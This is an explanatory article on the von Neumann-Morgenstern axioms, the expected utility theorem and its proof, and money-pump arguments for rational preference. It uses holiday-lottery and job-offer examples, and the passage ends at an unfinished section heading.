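# The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and which of them a rational agent must satisfy

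## What do the four axioms say?

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are four conditions on how an agent ranks options whose results depend partly on chance: completeness, transitivity, independence and the Archimedean axiom. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an agent whose preferences meet conditions like these chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Much of economics and decision theory treats expected utility as the standard of rational choice under risk. Whether that is justified depends largely on whether a rational agent has to satisfy the axioms, and the answer may differ between axioms.

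### Outcomes, lotteries and mixtures

Suppose that Nora's employer raffles off holidays among the staff. Nora may end up with a week at home, a week in the mountains, a week at the coast or the top prize of three weeks at the coast. Each of these is a final outcome if it covers everything Nora cares about. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a defence of the axioms, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. If she also cares who comes along, "a week at the coast" is not yet a final outcome, and a week there with her sister and a week there alone must be listed as separate outcomes.

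Here, a lottery is a probability distribution over finitely many final outcomes. A raffle ticket that gives Nora the coast with probability 0.7 and the mountains with probability 0.3 is a lottery. A voucher for the coast is also a lottery, because it gives the coast with probability 1.

A lottery can also be a prize in another lottery. Let A be the ticket just described, and let B give the coast with probability 0.2, the mountains with 0.3 and home with 0.5. If the organiser gives Nora ticket A with probability 0.6 and ticket B with probability 0.4, she holds the mixture 0.6A+0.4B. Her chance of the coast is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.3 for the mountains and 0.2 for home. (*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) is the source of these figures and states the axioms and the theorem in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs.) In general, pA+(1-p)C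 gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

If lotteries are defined as probability distributions over outcomes, the two-stage draw is the same lottery as a single ticket with odds of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This definition already includes what Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists as a fifth condition, the reduction of compound lotteries, under which an agent is indifferent between two arrangements that lead to the same rewards with the same probabilities. If someone enjoys the suspense of a second draw, that suspense belongs in the description of the outcome.

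The probabilities are fixed in advance. *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, an online guide from the HET Website, calls them "objective" and says the agent cannot influence them. Nora, for example, knows how many tickets are in the drum. An agent who has to supply its own probabilities for a horse race or an election needs a different theory, which the statistician L. J. Savage published in 1954.

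### Preference, indifference and the preferential gap

The basic relation is weak preference. Nora weakly prefers A to B, written A ≿ B, when she ranks A at least as high as B. She strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not. She is indifferent between them, written A ∼ B, when both A ≿ B and B ≿ A hold, and she has a preferential gap between them when neither holds.

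Nora strictly prefers a week at the coast to a week at home. She is indifferent between a coast week in room 12 and one in room 14, which is identical. The coast has swimming and the mountains have quiet, and she ranks neither above the other, but she would not call them equally good either.

Nora may pick either option both when she is indifferent and when she has a gap, so her choice alone doesn't distinguish the two. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that if an agent's preferences satisfy every axiom and we relabel all its indifferences as gaps, the relabelled agent is in practice equivalent to the old one. The distinction therefore needs a practical test, and the usual one is how the agent responds to small changes. If room 14 comes with a free breakfast, Nora takes it, but if the coast week comes with a free breakfast, she still does not rank it above the mountains. The small-improvement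 argument against completeness relies on cases like the second.

A person can prefer one lottery, or probability distribution over outcomes, to another. For example, a nine-in-ten chance of $10 is plainly better than a four-in-ten chance of it. Talk of preferring distributions can sound odd because, as HET Website remarks, people eat apples and not probabilities. But a preference between two outcomes is just a preference between two lotteries that give those outcomes for certain, so starting from lotteries loses nothing.

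### The axioms one by one

Completeness is the absence of gaps. For any lotteries A and B:

A ≿ B or B ≿ A (or both).

Nora's preference for the coast over home satisfies this axiom, as does her indifference between the two rooms. Her attitude to the coast and the mountains violates it. The axiom covers all lotteries, so ranking the outcomes is not enough. A colleague who prefers the coast to the mountains and the mountains to home could still have no view on whether a guaranteed week in the mountains is better than a 60% chance of the coast and a 40% chance of home.

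*Money-Pump Arguments* defines a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. On this reading, a finite mind can satisfy completeness without storing a ranking of every pair of options, just as a pocket calculator computes sums on request without storing them all.

Transitivity lets rankings be chained together:

if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.

Nora prefers three weeks at the coast to one week there, one week there to a week at home, and three weeks there to a week at home, so her preferences satisfy transitivity. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of Maurice, whose preferences violate transitivity because they form a cycle. He would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying at home would be cowardly.

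Maurice's preferences may only appear to form a circle. Perhaps staying at home out of cowardice and staying at home out of boredom are different final outcomes, in which case he has four options to rank and no circle. This reply needs a limit, because a fine enough description of the outcomes would otherwise excuse any pattern of choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* sets this limit by counting two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Maurice may then be entitled to his distinction, since a person can reasonably care about cowardice. Under this rule, we need a view about what it is rational to care about before we can tell whether somebody has broken an axiom.

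Transitivity also rules out some preferences that contain no circle of strict preference. If Nora can feel a difference of a whole degree in the temperature of the sea but not half a degree, she may be indifferent between 19 and 19.5 degrees and between 19.5 and 20, yet prefer 20 to 19. These preferences violate the axiom because she considers 19 at least as good as 19.5, and 19.5 at least as good as 20, but does not consider 19 at least as good as 20.

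Independence concerns mixtures. In the form used from here on:

if A ≻ B, then pA+(1-p)C ≻ pB+(1-p)C, for every C and every p above 0 and at most 1.

(At p = 0 both mixtures would be C.) The reasoning behind the axiom is that both mixtures give C with the same probability, so Nora's choice between them matters only if C does not come up, in which case one gives her A and the other gives her B. Nor can C make A more valuable, as a right shoe does a left one, because she never gets both. For example, if Nora prefers the coast to home, the axiom requires her to prefer a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of the coast and otherwise the mountains to a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of home and otherwise the mountains.

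The following preferences, adapted from an example with sums of money in *Money-Pump Arguments*, violate independence. Nora prefers a guaranteed week at the coast to an even chance of three weeks there, because the gamble might leave her at home. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of three weeks to a two-in-three chance of one week, with home as the alternative in both, because now she might end up at home whatever she picks and three weeks is the better prize. Each preference seems sensible on its own. But the second pair of options is the first pair mixed with "home" at p = 2/3 (two thirds of an even chance is one third), so independence requires her to prefer the single week in both cases. The French economist Maurice Allais built his famous objection to the axiom on preferences of this shape.

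Independence has weaker and stronger forms. A weaker one says that if A ≻ B, the mixture with B must not be strictly preferred to the mixture with A, though the agent may be indifferent between the mixtures or unable to rank them. This form is too weak to yield the utility theorem when combined with the other three axioms. A stronger one says that A ≿ B if and only if the mixture with A is weakly preferred to the mixture with B. In *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), Fishburn and Wakker set out forms for strict preference, weak preference and indifference, and note that these are equivalent given suitable ordering and continuity conditions. The choice of form therefore matters most to someone who doubts completeness or the Archimedean axiom.

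The Archimedean axiom, which many authors call continuity, excludes options that are infinitely better or worse than others:

if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA+(1-p)C ≻ B ≻ qA+(1-q)C.

Let A be three weeks at the coast, B one week there and C a week at home. Nora would give up the certain week at the coast for a 99% chance of three weeks, but not for a 1% chance, so she satisfies the axiom for this trio. Now let C be dying in a crash on the way. If Nora would refuse any chance of C, however tiny, to get three weeks instead of one, then no p below 1 makes the mixture better than B, and she breaks the axiom. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a similar example with candy bars and sudden death. The axiom also fails if someone prefers any chance of A, however tiny, to B. Someone with an estranged brother in the mountains, for example, might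 prefer any chance of a reconciliation, with a week at home otherwise, to a certain week at the coast.

The strict signs in "A ≻ B ≻ C" matter. Li states the axiom with weak preferences instead, requiring only that A be strictly better than C. This allows B to be A itself, in which case the axiom requires some mixture of A and the worse lottery C to be better than A. Independence rules that out, so on a literal reading only an agent indifferent between all lotteries could satisfy Li's list.

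The four axioms restrict only how Nora's preferences relate to one another, not what she prefers. She could rank home above the coast, or a wet week above a dry one, and satisfy all of them. A single unranked pair violates completeness, but violating any of the other axioms involves several comparisons. Violating the Archimedean axiom involves infinitely many, since Nora's refusal has to hold at every probability short of certainty, so no finite list of her choices could prove that she violates it.

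### Where the axioms came from

The idea of maximising expected utility goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. By the early twentieth, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that numerical utilities meant anything, since choosing tea over coffee shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than a ranking, and von Neumann later rediscovered this. The 1944 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* discussed the axioms mainly in qualitative terms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had promised to publish the proof in a journal, but found it more convenient to add it as an appendix to the second edition in 1947.

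Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence among the axioms in their book, and Fishburn and Wakker explain why. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's basic objects were not lotteries but "utilities", each corresponding to a whole class of lotteries between which the agent is indifferent. They then mixed these classes by probability as if they were single lotteries. That makes sense only if swapping one member of a class for another never changes the rank of the mixture, so that A ∼ B guarantees pA+(1-p)C ∼ pB+(1-p)C. This condition is independence for indifference, and they assumed it implicitly by adopting this notation. They compared the step to adding masses, where any object can replace another of equal mass. Physicists had established that fact by experiment, but nobody had done the same for preferences.

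Norman Dalkey spotted the hidden assumption in 1949, but few people noticed. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of independence in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, and neither claimed it as new. Paul Samuelson heard of it from Marschak that year and was slow to accept it. Savage persuaded him, at first with a book-making argument, which shows that someone who violates the axiom would accept bets that guarantee a loss. Samuelson came to prefer the argument that A and C are mutually exclusive. Many later writers wrongly credited him with the axiom. In 1952, Edmond Malinvaud published an explanation of how the original theory had already contained it. The four axioms in general use today follow a version that N. E. Jensen published in 1967.

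### Three different claims about an axiom

These conditions are called axioms because they are premises of a theorem. The theorem is that an agent has an expected-utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy all four. Each axiom is therefore provably necessary for having such a function.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the case for expected utility as an argument whose first premise is that rational preferences satisfy the axioms and whose second premise is the theorem. The theorem does not support the first premise, so anyone who wants the conclusion has to argue for completeness, transitivity, independence and the Archimedean axiom on other grounds.

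A third claim is that actual agents satisfy an axiom, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it. Li calls completeness an idealisation because people find some options hard to compare. Independence predicts behaviour badly enough that, according to Fishburn and Wakker, economists developed rival theories mainly to describe what people do, while some still defended the axiom as a rule for what people ought to do. Such experiments don't refute the claim that a rational agent must satisfy an axiom, because a choice that many people make may still be a mistake.

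The utility theorem fails without the Archimedean axiom, but it is harder to show that a rational agent must satisfy it. *Money-Pump Arguments* tries to show that violating an axiom leads an agent to pay for what it could have kept for free. It claims to succeed for the other three axioms, but for the Archimedean axiom it offers only what it calls "almost a money-pump argument".

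## How do the four axioms produce a utility function?

The utility theorem is about preferences over lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. Such preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and the Archimedean axiom if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that for all lotteries L and M:

L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

EU(L) is the expected utility of L. If L gives the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then

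EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose a colleague of Nora's has utility 10 for the coast, 5 for the mountains and 0 for home. The raffle ticket gives him these outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its expected utility for him is 5 + 1.5 + 0 = 6.5 (the figures are Li's). The theorem also has a uniqueness part, by which any other function v that represents the same preferences must equal au + b for some numbers a and b, with a above zero.

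It is easy to show that an agent with such a function satisfies the axioms. The harder direction is to start from the axioms and build u from the agent's comparisons. For example, let A be three weeks at the coast, B one week there and C a week at home. Nora can compare any two of these, and we suppose for now that her preferences over lotteries between them satisfy all four axioms.

### Ranking the outcomes

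Completeness guarantees that Nora ranks any two outcomes one way or the other, or ties them. Transitivity makes these comparisons fit into a single list. Because there are finitely many outcomes, the list has a top and a bottom, and Nora's runs A, B, C. (If the top and bottom tie, she is indifferent between everything and any constant function will serve as u. From here on, A ≻ C.)

Without completeness, there may be no best outcome. If Nora were choosing only between the coast and the mountains, nothing would rank above either of them, but neither would rank at least as high as the other. There may also be no best outcome without transitivity, because preferences can then run in a circle, as Maurice's do. Whichever option he picks, he likes another one better.

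### A higher chance of the best outcome is better

Now consider tickets that give either A or C. If p is greater than q, then

pA+(1-p)C ≻ qA+(1-q)C.

This follows from two uses of independence. Take p = 0.7 and q = 0.35, and write M for the ticket 0.7A+0.3C. Nora prefers A to C. If we mix each with C, giving the added C a weight of 0.3, A becomes M and C stays the same, so M ≻ C. If we then mix M and C each with M, half and half, M stays the same and C becomes 0.35A+0.65C, so M ≻ 0.35A+0.65C. The same argument covers every other pair of probabilities if the added M has a weight of q/p instead of one half.

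An agent who violates independence could prefer A to C and yet prefer a coin toss between them to any other ticket, with tickets getting worse as the chance of A rises or falls from one half. Some outcome might then be exactly as good as two different tickets, so there would be no single number to assign to it.

### Finding the matching ticket

To find where B lies between A and C, Nora compares it with tickets that give A with probability p and C otherwise. At p = 0 the ticket is C, which is worse than B, and at p = 1 it is A, which is better. Raising p always improves the ticket, so there is a threshold value of p below which every ticket is worse than B and above which none is.

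Suppose the threshold is 0.6. By completeness, the ticket 0.6A+0.4C is worse than B, better than B or exactly as good.

If it were worse, then A ≻ B ≻ 0.6A+0.4C, and the Archimedean axiom would provide a mixture of A and this ticket that is still worse than B. But that mixture gives A with a probability above 0.6, and no such ticket is worse than B. If 0.6A+0.4C were better than B, the axiom would provide a mixture of it with C that is still better than B. That mixture gives A with a probability below 0.6, and every such ticket is worse than B. The only possibility left is indifference:

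B ∼ 0.6A+0.4C.

We can therefore set u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.6 and u(C) = 0. In general, an outcome's utility is the probability that its matching ticket gives the best outcome.

Without the Archimedean axiom, there may be no ticket that matches B. If C is the fatal crash that Nora will not risk at any odds, every ticket with p below 1 is worse than B and the ticket with p = 1 is better, so none matches B. No number works for u(B) either, because it would have to be less than 1, since A is better than B, and also greater than every number below 1.

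Without completeness, there may be a range of probabilities instead of a single threshold. Nora might prefer a week in the mountains to any ticket with less than a 0.4 chance of three weeks at the coast, prefer any ticket with more than a 0.8 chance to the week in the mountains, and have no ranking in between. Picking any one number from 0.4 to 0.8 as the utility of the week in the mountains would then be arbitrary, which is why theories without completeness use a set of utility functions instead of one.

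### Substituting the tickets into a lottery

Suppose the raffle organiser offers Nora 0.5B+0.5C, a ticket that gives her an even chance of one week at the coast or staying home. Since B is exactly as good as 0.6A+0.4C, we can replace B with 0.6A+0.4C. Her chance of A is now 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and her chance of C is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7. So 0.5B+0.5C is exactly as good as 0.3A+0.7C.

We can do this with any lottery by replacing each outcome with its matching ticket, one at a time. By transitivity, the agent considers the final lottery exactly as good as the original. The final lottery has only A and C as outcomes, and the chance of A, the best outcome, is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). This is the original lottery's expected utility on this scale.

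The substitution relies on independence, but in a form for indifference: if B ∼ M, then 0.5B+0.5C ∼ 0.5M+0.5C. HET Website states independence for weak preference in both directions, so the indifference form follows immediately. The version in this report mentions only strict preference, and then the Archimedean axiom has to help. Suppose that B ∼ M but that 0.5B+0.5C were better than 0.5M+0.5C. Let M′ be M with a small extra chance of A. Then M′ is better than M and so better than B, and by independence 0.5M′+0.5C is better than 0.5B+0.5C, however small the extra chance. The lottery with B would thus be better than the lottery with M, but worse than every improved version of it. The Archimedean axiom forbids this, because it requires some small enough improvement to leave the lottery with M still behind. (If nothing is better than B, a slightly worsened version does the same job.)

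Nora's holiday preferences, which violated independence in the previous section, show why the axiom is needed. She preferred a one-in-three chance of A to a two-in-three chance of B, with C otherwise. Suppose she is indifferent between B for certain and a 0.6 chance of A, again with C otherwise. Independence then implies that the two-in-three chance of B is as good as a 0.4 chance of A, and so better than the one-in-three chance she actually prefers. B is worth less to her when she might end up at home anyway. Its value therefore depends on what else is in the lottery, and no fixed number u(B) can be right both when B is certain and when it isn't.

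### Comparing two lotteries

Each lottery now has an equivalent ticket for A or C, and of any two tickets, the one with the higher chance of A is better. By transitivity, the original lotteries rank in the same order as their tickets. If Nora is indifferent between L and its ticket, prefers that ticket to the one for M, and is indifferent between M and its ticket, then she prefers L to M. Without transitivity, we couldn't infer her preference between L and M from the ranking of their tickets.

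Suppose the organiser lets Nora swap 0.5B+0.5C for 0.35A+0.65C. The first ticket is worth 0.3 and the second 0.35, so she swaps, even though the second is more likely to leave her at home. To make the first ticket as good as the second, the organiser would have to raise its chance of the single week from 50% to about 58%, since 0.35/0.6 ≈ 0.583.

Nora has only ranked three outcomes and stated one indifference. Together with the axioms, these determine her preferences between all of the infinitely many lotteries over A, B and C. With ten outcomes, she would need to state at most eight such indifferences, one for each outcome between the best and the worst. Anyone who accepts the axioms therefore commits to preferences between a great many lotteries they have never compared.

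### From the utility function back to the axioms

Now suppose we start with u and define L ≿ M to mean that EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other, so the preferences are complete. They are transitive because "at least as great as" is transitive for numbers.

For independence, what matters is that the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts:

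EU(pL+(1-p)N) = p·EU(L) + (1-p)·EU(N).

If we mix L and M with the same N, giving L and M the same probability p, then N adds the same amount to the expected utility of both mixtures. The mixtures' expected utilities therefore differ by p times the difference between EU(L) and EU(M), which has the same sign as that difference whenever p is above zero.

The Archimedean axiom holds because utilities are ordinary finite numbers. If EU(L) > EU(M) > EU(N), the mixture pL+(1-p)N is exactly level with M when

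p = (EU(M) − EU(N)) / (EU(L) − EU(N)).

This fraction lies strictly between 0 and 1. A slightly higher p makes the mixture better than M, and a slightly lower one makes it worse. The argument would fail if u could take infinite values, so a real-valued utility function cannot express the view that death is infinitely bad.

### How much of the function is arbitrary

Setting u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 was a choice, and we could have used 30 and 20 instead. Once we fix those two numbers, however, nothing is left to choose. If v also represents Nora's preferences, it must give B the same value as the ticket B matches, so

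v(B) = 0.6v(A) + 0.4v(C) = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26.

In general, v = au + b, where a is v(A) − v(C) and b is v(C). Conversely, multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant does the same to every expected utility, so the ranking of lotteries does not change.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares utility scales with temperature scales. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so the second temperature is "twice as hot" only on the Celsius scale. Whether one outcome is "twice as good" as another likewise depends on the utility scale. Ratios of differences stay the same when the scale changes, so on either utility scale the step from C to B is one and a half times the step from B to A.

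The utilities record more than a ranking, so Li understates the uniqueness result in commenting that it fits the view of utility as an ordinal concept. If only the ranking mattered, we could square Nora's utilities to get 1, 0.36 and 0, which keep A, B and C in the same order. But a coin toss between A and C would then have an expected utility of 0.5 and beat B, while Nora prefers B to the coin toss.

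The best and worst outcomes are also just convenient reference points. The method in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* starts from any two outcomes the agent does not rank equally. Suppose home has utility 0 and one week at the coast has utility 1. Nora is indifferent between that week and a ticket with a 0.6 chance of three weeks and otherwise home, so 1 = 0.6u(three weeks), and three weeks have utility 5/3. For an outcome worse than home, such as a week in a leaking tent, we look for a ticket that includes it and is exactly as good as home. If that ticket gives a 0.25 chance of the week at the coast and otherwise the tent, then 0 = 0.25 + 0.75u(tent), and the tent has utility −1/3.

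The HET Website uses the same idea to extend the theorem to cases with no best or worst outcome, such as sums of money without an upper limit. Its proof assigns a utility to every lottery ranked between two reference lotteries, then widens the range step by step, rescaling each time so that the reference lotteries keep the values 1 and 0. The utilities agree wherever two ranges overlap. Each lottery still has only finitely many outcomes.

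### Machine-checked proofs

A small error in the wording of an axiom can ruin the theorem. The HET Website's version of independence allows a mixing weight of 0, at which both mixtures are the same lottery. Because the axiom is an "if and only if" condition, taken literally it then makes the agent indifferent between all lotteries. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can catch some of these errors.

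Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, prove both directions in the proof assistant Isabelle for any finite, non-empty set of outcomes. They exclude the weight 0. They use the two-way form of independence for weak preference, and their continuity axiom is that some mixture of the best and worst of three lotteries is exactly as good as the middle one. The threshold and substitution arguments above derive both conditions from this report's axioms, so the Isabelle proof confirms that these axioms suffice, provided those two arguments are sound. The main Isabelle theorem does not cover uniqueness.

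Li's proof in Lean adds less than it seems to, because only an agent indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy Li's continuity axiom together with the other axioms, as the previous section noted. A constant function represents that agent's preferences, so the conclusion is true, but it does not apply to anyone who prefers one lottery to another. Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from the axioms as typed, so a person still has to check that they are the right axioms.

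### What the numbers mean

Nora's utility of 0.6 for B means that she is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of A and a 0.4 chance of C. It summarises her preferences and need not measure pleasure. Suppose three weeks at the coast would give her twice the pleasure of one week, and home would give her none. On a scale from 0 to 1, her pleasure from B would be 0.5, but her utility for B would still be 0.6. The two numbers can differ because she may prefer not to gamble with her pleasure. We also cannot compare her 0.6 with her colleague's 10 to decide who would enjoy the coast more, because each scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

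The utility function doesn't cause her choices either. We derived the utilities of 0.3 and 0.35 from her preferences, so it would be circular to say that she prefers the second ticket because its utility is higher. An agent could calculate utilities before choosing, but the theorem applies equally to one who has never heard of utility. This is why economists say that the agent chooses *as if* it were maximising expected utility.

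*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that reading utilities off preferences does not make everybody maximise expected utility by definition, because the method can fail. The method finds no utility function for someone who refuses any risk of a crash, or for the version of Nora who violates independence. The textbook also lists a separate premise that the function the method finds is the agent's true utility function. Anyone who takes utility to be the strength of a desire, or a quantity of wellbeing, needs this premise, and the theorem does not establish it.

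The shape of u reflects the agent's attitude to risk. When outcomes are amounts of something, such as weeks or money, we can draw utility as a curve. The agent is risk-averse if the curve flattens as the amount grows (concave) and risk-seeking if it steepens (convex). Nora's first week at the coast adds 0.6 to her utility, and the next two together add 0.4. A one-in-three chance of three weeks gives her one week on average, but its expected utility is only 0.33, so she prefers one week for certain, which has a utility of 0.6.

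The curve could have this shape because Nora gets bored after a week, or because she would enjoy every day equally but dislikes gambling with holidays. Both attitudes can produce the same preferences over lotteries and hence the same u. The theorem rules out any caution beyond what the curve already expresses. If Nora had valued security more, she would have been indifferent between B and a ticket with a higher chance of A, so u(B) would have been higher. Some critics of independence think a rational agent may be cautious in ways that no such curve can capture.

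### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is about how Nora ranks pairs of lotteries. Nobody offers her a trade, charges her a fee or asks her to choose twice, and the proof involves no losses, exploitation or dominated choices. Li remarks, when introducing transitivity, that preference cycles expose an agent to money pumps, but the derivation does not use this remark.

So the theorem shows that Maurice has no utility function, but not that he is worse off without one. The same is true of Nora and her gap between the coast and the mountains. She can accept every step of the proof and reply that she never wanted a utility function. To persuade her that the gap is irrational, we would need to show that it can lead her to a choice that is worse by her own standards.

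## How can breaking an axiom lead to a dominated choice?

A money-pump argument describes a series of offers in which preferences that violate an axiom lead the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. This choice is dominated because another plan would have left the agent with the same thing and more money. The exploiter who makes the offers must be someone who "doesn't know more than the agent himself" (*Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*), because losing money to a better-informed trader doesn't show that the agent's preferences are bad.

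The method is classically used against a cycle of strict preferences, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, like Maurice's. Preferences can violate transitivity without forming a cycle, but the method is simplest for cycles.

### Mr. S. and the department head

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, imagined a Mr. S., to whom a cynical department head offers a choice of three jobs:

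- A: a full professorship that pays $5,000 a year
- B: an associate professorship that pays $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship that pays $6,000

Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C because in each case the higher rank outweighs a small difference in salary. But he prefers C to A because the extra $1,000 in salary outweighs the difference in rank.

The head, who knows all this, lets Mr. S. have the associate professorship instead of the assistant one for $25, and then the full professorship for another $25. As Mr. S. walks away, $50 poorer, the head calls him back, suggests that he would rather be an assistant professor, and offers to arrange that too, on a condition. The story ends before the head names the condition. A third payment of $25 would bring the total to $75 and return Mr. S. to the job he started with, and the head could then repeat the process.

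Davidson and colleagues got the example from Norman Dalkey, who had earlier spotted the hidden independence assumption in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. They used it to illustrate their argument that a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other, since Mr. S. has no such option. The name "money pump" dates from 1965, when other writers were presenting the loss itself as the evidence of irrationality.

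*The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) points out that this argument has two steps. It first claims that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited, and then that being exploitable in this way is irrational. Critics have disputed both steps.

### Why looking ahead defeats the standard pump

In what became the standard version, Mr. S. already holds A and pays only once. The head offers him C for A, then B for C, and he accepts both trades. Finally, the head offers A⁻ for B, where A⁻ is the full professorship minus $25. Mr. S. thinks A is worth $25 more than B, so he accepts this too and ends up with the job he started with, but $25 poorer.

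This works only if Mr. S. treats every offer as if it were the last. If the head lays out the whole scheme in advance, Mr. S. can use backward induction, predicting his last choice first and working back from it. At the third offer he would take A⁻ over B, so accepting the second offer would get him A⁻ in the end, while refusing it would leave him with C. He prefers C to A, and so presumably to A⁻, which means he would refuse the second offer even though he prefers B to C. Accepting the first offer therefore gets him C and refusing it leaves him with A, so he accepts, stops at C and pays nothing.

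In 2000 Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that works on Mr. S. even if he looks ahead. The head makes three rounds of offers and repeats any offer that Mr. S. refuses. In the last round Mr. S. accepts whatever he is offered, because he always prefers it to what he has and no more offers will follow. Reasoning backward from that round, he finds that refusing the first offer would lead to B and accepting it would lead to A⁻. He prefers A⁻, so he makes all three trades.

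The weak point is the assumption that Mr. S. must be confident of reasoning well even after he has reasoned badly. Suppose he expects that if he accepted the first offer, he would then blunder and finish with C. Refusing would lead to B, so accepting would be a mistake. He would then be predicting blunders only on a path that he could reach only by making a mistake, which is coherent.

### The Upfront Money Pump

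*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this problem by reversing the order of the offers. Mr. S. again starts with A, and the offers stop once he accepts one.

1. At node 1, he can swap A for A⁻, which means handing over $25 for nothing, or go on.
2. At node 2, he can swap A for B or go on.
3. At node 3, he can swap A for C or keep A.

If he refuses all three offers, he keeps A for free.

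At node 3 he would take C, because he prefers it to A. Going on at node 2 therefore means getting C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B. Going on at node 1 therefore means getting B, and he prefers A⁻ to B, so he pays the $25 there. The payment is sensible given how he would choose later, because it saves him from ending up with B, but only his own preferences would have led him to B.

The same design works for circles of any length, with one offer for each option, and it can extract more than $25. Suppose Mr. S. would keep the same circular preferences however much money he had lost, and a one-cent difference never changed which option he preferred. The head could then prepare a little over 100 million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before. By backward induction, Mr. S. would accept the first and pay $1,000,000.02 for the job he already had. A man earning $5,000 a year is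 unlikely to have preferences that robust, but the argument only requires him to pay something for what he could have kept for free.

### Why less self-trust is enough

At each node of the Upfront Money Pump, backward induction recommends a choice that ends the problem. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show by contradiction that the agent therefore needs to trust its later rationality only at nodes it can reach without making a mistake.

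Suppose it is rational for Mr. S. to refuse A⁻. He then arrives at node 2 without a mistake, so he is still rational and still trusts himself. Suppose it is also rational to refuse B. He then arrives at node 3 without a mistake, and he will take C. But he can foresee this at node 2, and he prefers B to C, so refusing B wasn't rational. He will therefore take B at node 2. He can foresee that at node 1, and he prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing A⁻ wasn't rational either.

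The proof requires no assumption about how Mr. S. would behave after a blunder. The same reasoning fails for Rabinowicz's older pump. To show that refusing the first offer in that pump is irrational, we would need to know that accepting it leads to A⁻, and we can't know this if accepting might itself be a mistake that undermines his later choices.

Two other pumps don't rely on backward induction, but they need extra assumptions. In Tom Dougherty's pump, the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and swaps a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B for one of A at a small charge. The agent prefers to make each swap whether or not it makes the others, and ends up with its original bundle minus the charge. This requires goods that come in units and preferences that don't depend on how many units the agent already has, so the pump doesn't apply to professorships.

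In John Cantwell's pump, Mr. S. first picks one of three pairs of jobs: A⁻ or B, B⁻ or C, C⁻ or A. Whichever pair he picks, he takes the job with a charge (marked ⁻), although he could have had the same job free by picking a different pair. But if he started with A and ends with C⁻, he prefers what he has now to what he had before, and the head has given up a job to get his money. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that this is exploitation.

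### What the argument assumes

Mr. S. knows the whole decision tree, meaning every choice he may face and where each one leads, and his preferences stay the same throughout.

He is also willing to pay something for what he prefers. If he refused to give up even a cent to have A instead of B, the head could not charge him. The argument assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one option prefers it by some margin. This resembles the Archimedean axiom but concerns small losses rather than small probabilities. It looks doubtful for someone who cares only about things that come in indivisible units, such as the smallest coin. *Money-Pump Arguments* suggests that the head could instead give such a person a small chance of having to pay. The head would no longer be sure of a profit but would still risk nothing.

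Backward induction relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational choice at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. At node 3 Mr. S. can reach A and C, so he compares only those. He has just turned down B and had earlier planned to keep A, but neither fact affects which option is rational for him now.

We also cannot let him redescribe the outcomes as he likes. A full professorship minus $25 has to be the same outcome whether he gets it by paying the head or in some other way.

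Finally, to conclude that the agent is irrational, *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that a rational agent does not knowingly pay for what it could keep by refusing every offer. Some critics reply that Mr. S. could not have kept A, because at node 1 he can choose A⁻ but cannot make his later self refuse B and C. Gustafsson accepts that paying at node 1 is the right choice given Mr. S.'s preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, since they alone prevent Mr. S. from keeping A.

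Brian Hedden has compared Mr. S.'s position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players each do what is best for themselves and end up with a result that is worse for both. If neither player is irrational, perhaps a person whose choices at different times lead to a worse result isn't irrational either. Gustafsson replies that the two prisoners want different things, whereas Mr. S. at node 1 and Mr. S. at node 3 have the same preferences and full knowledge of what has happened, so one would expect them to be able to cooperate.

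### Refusing to trade

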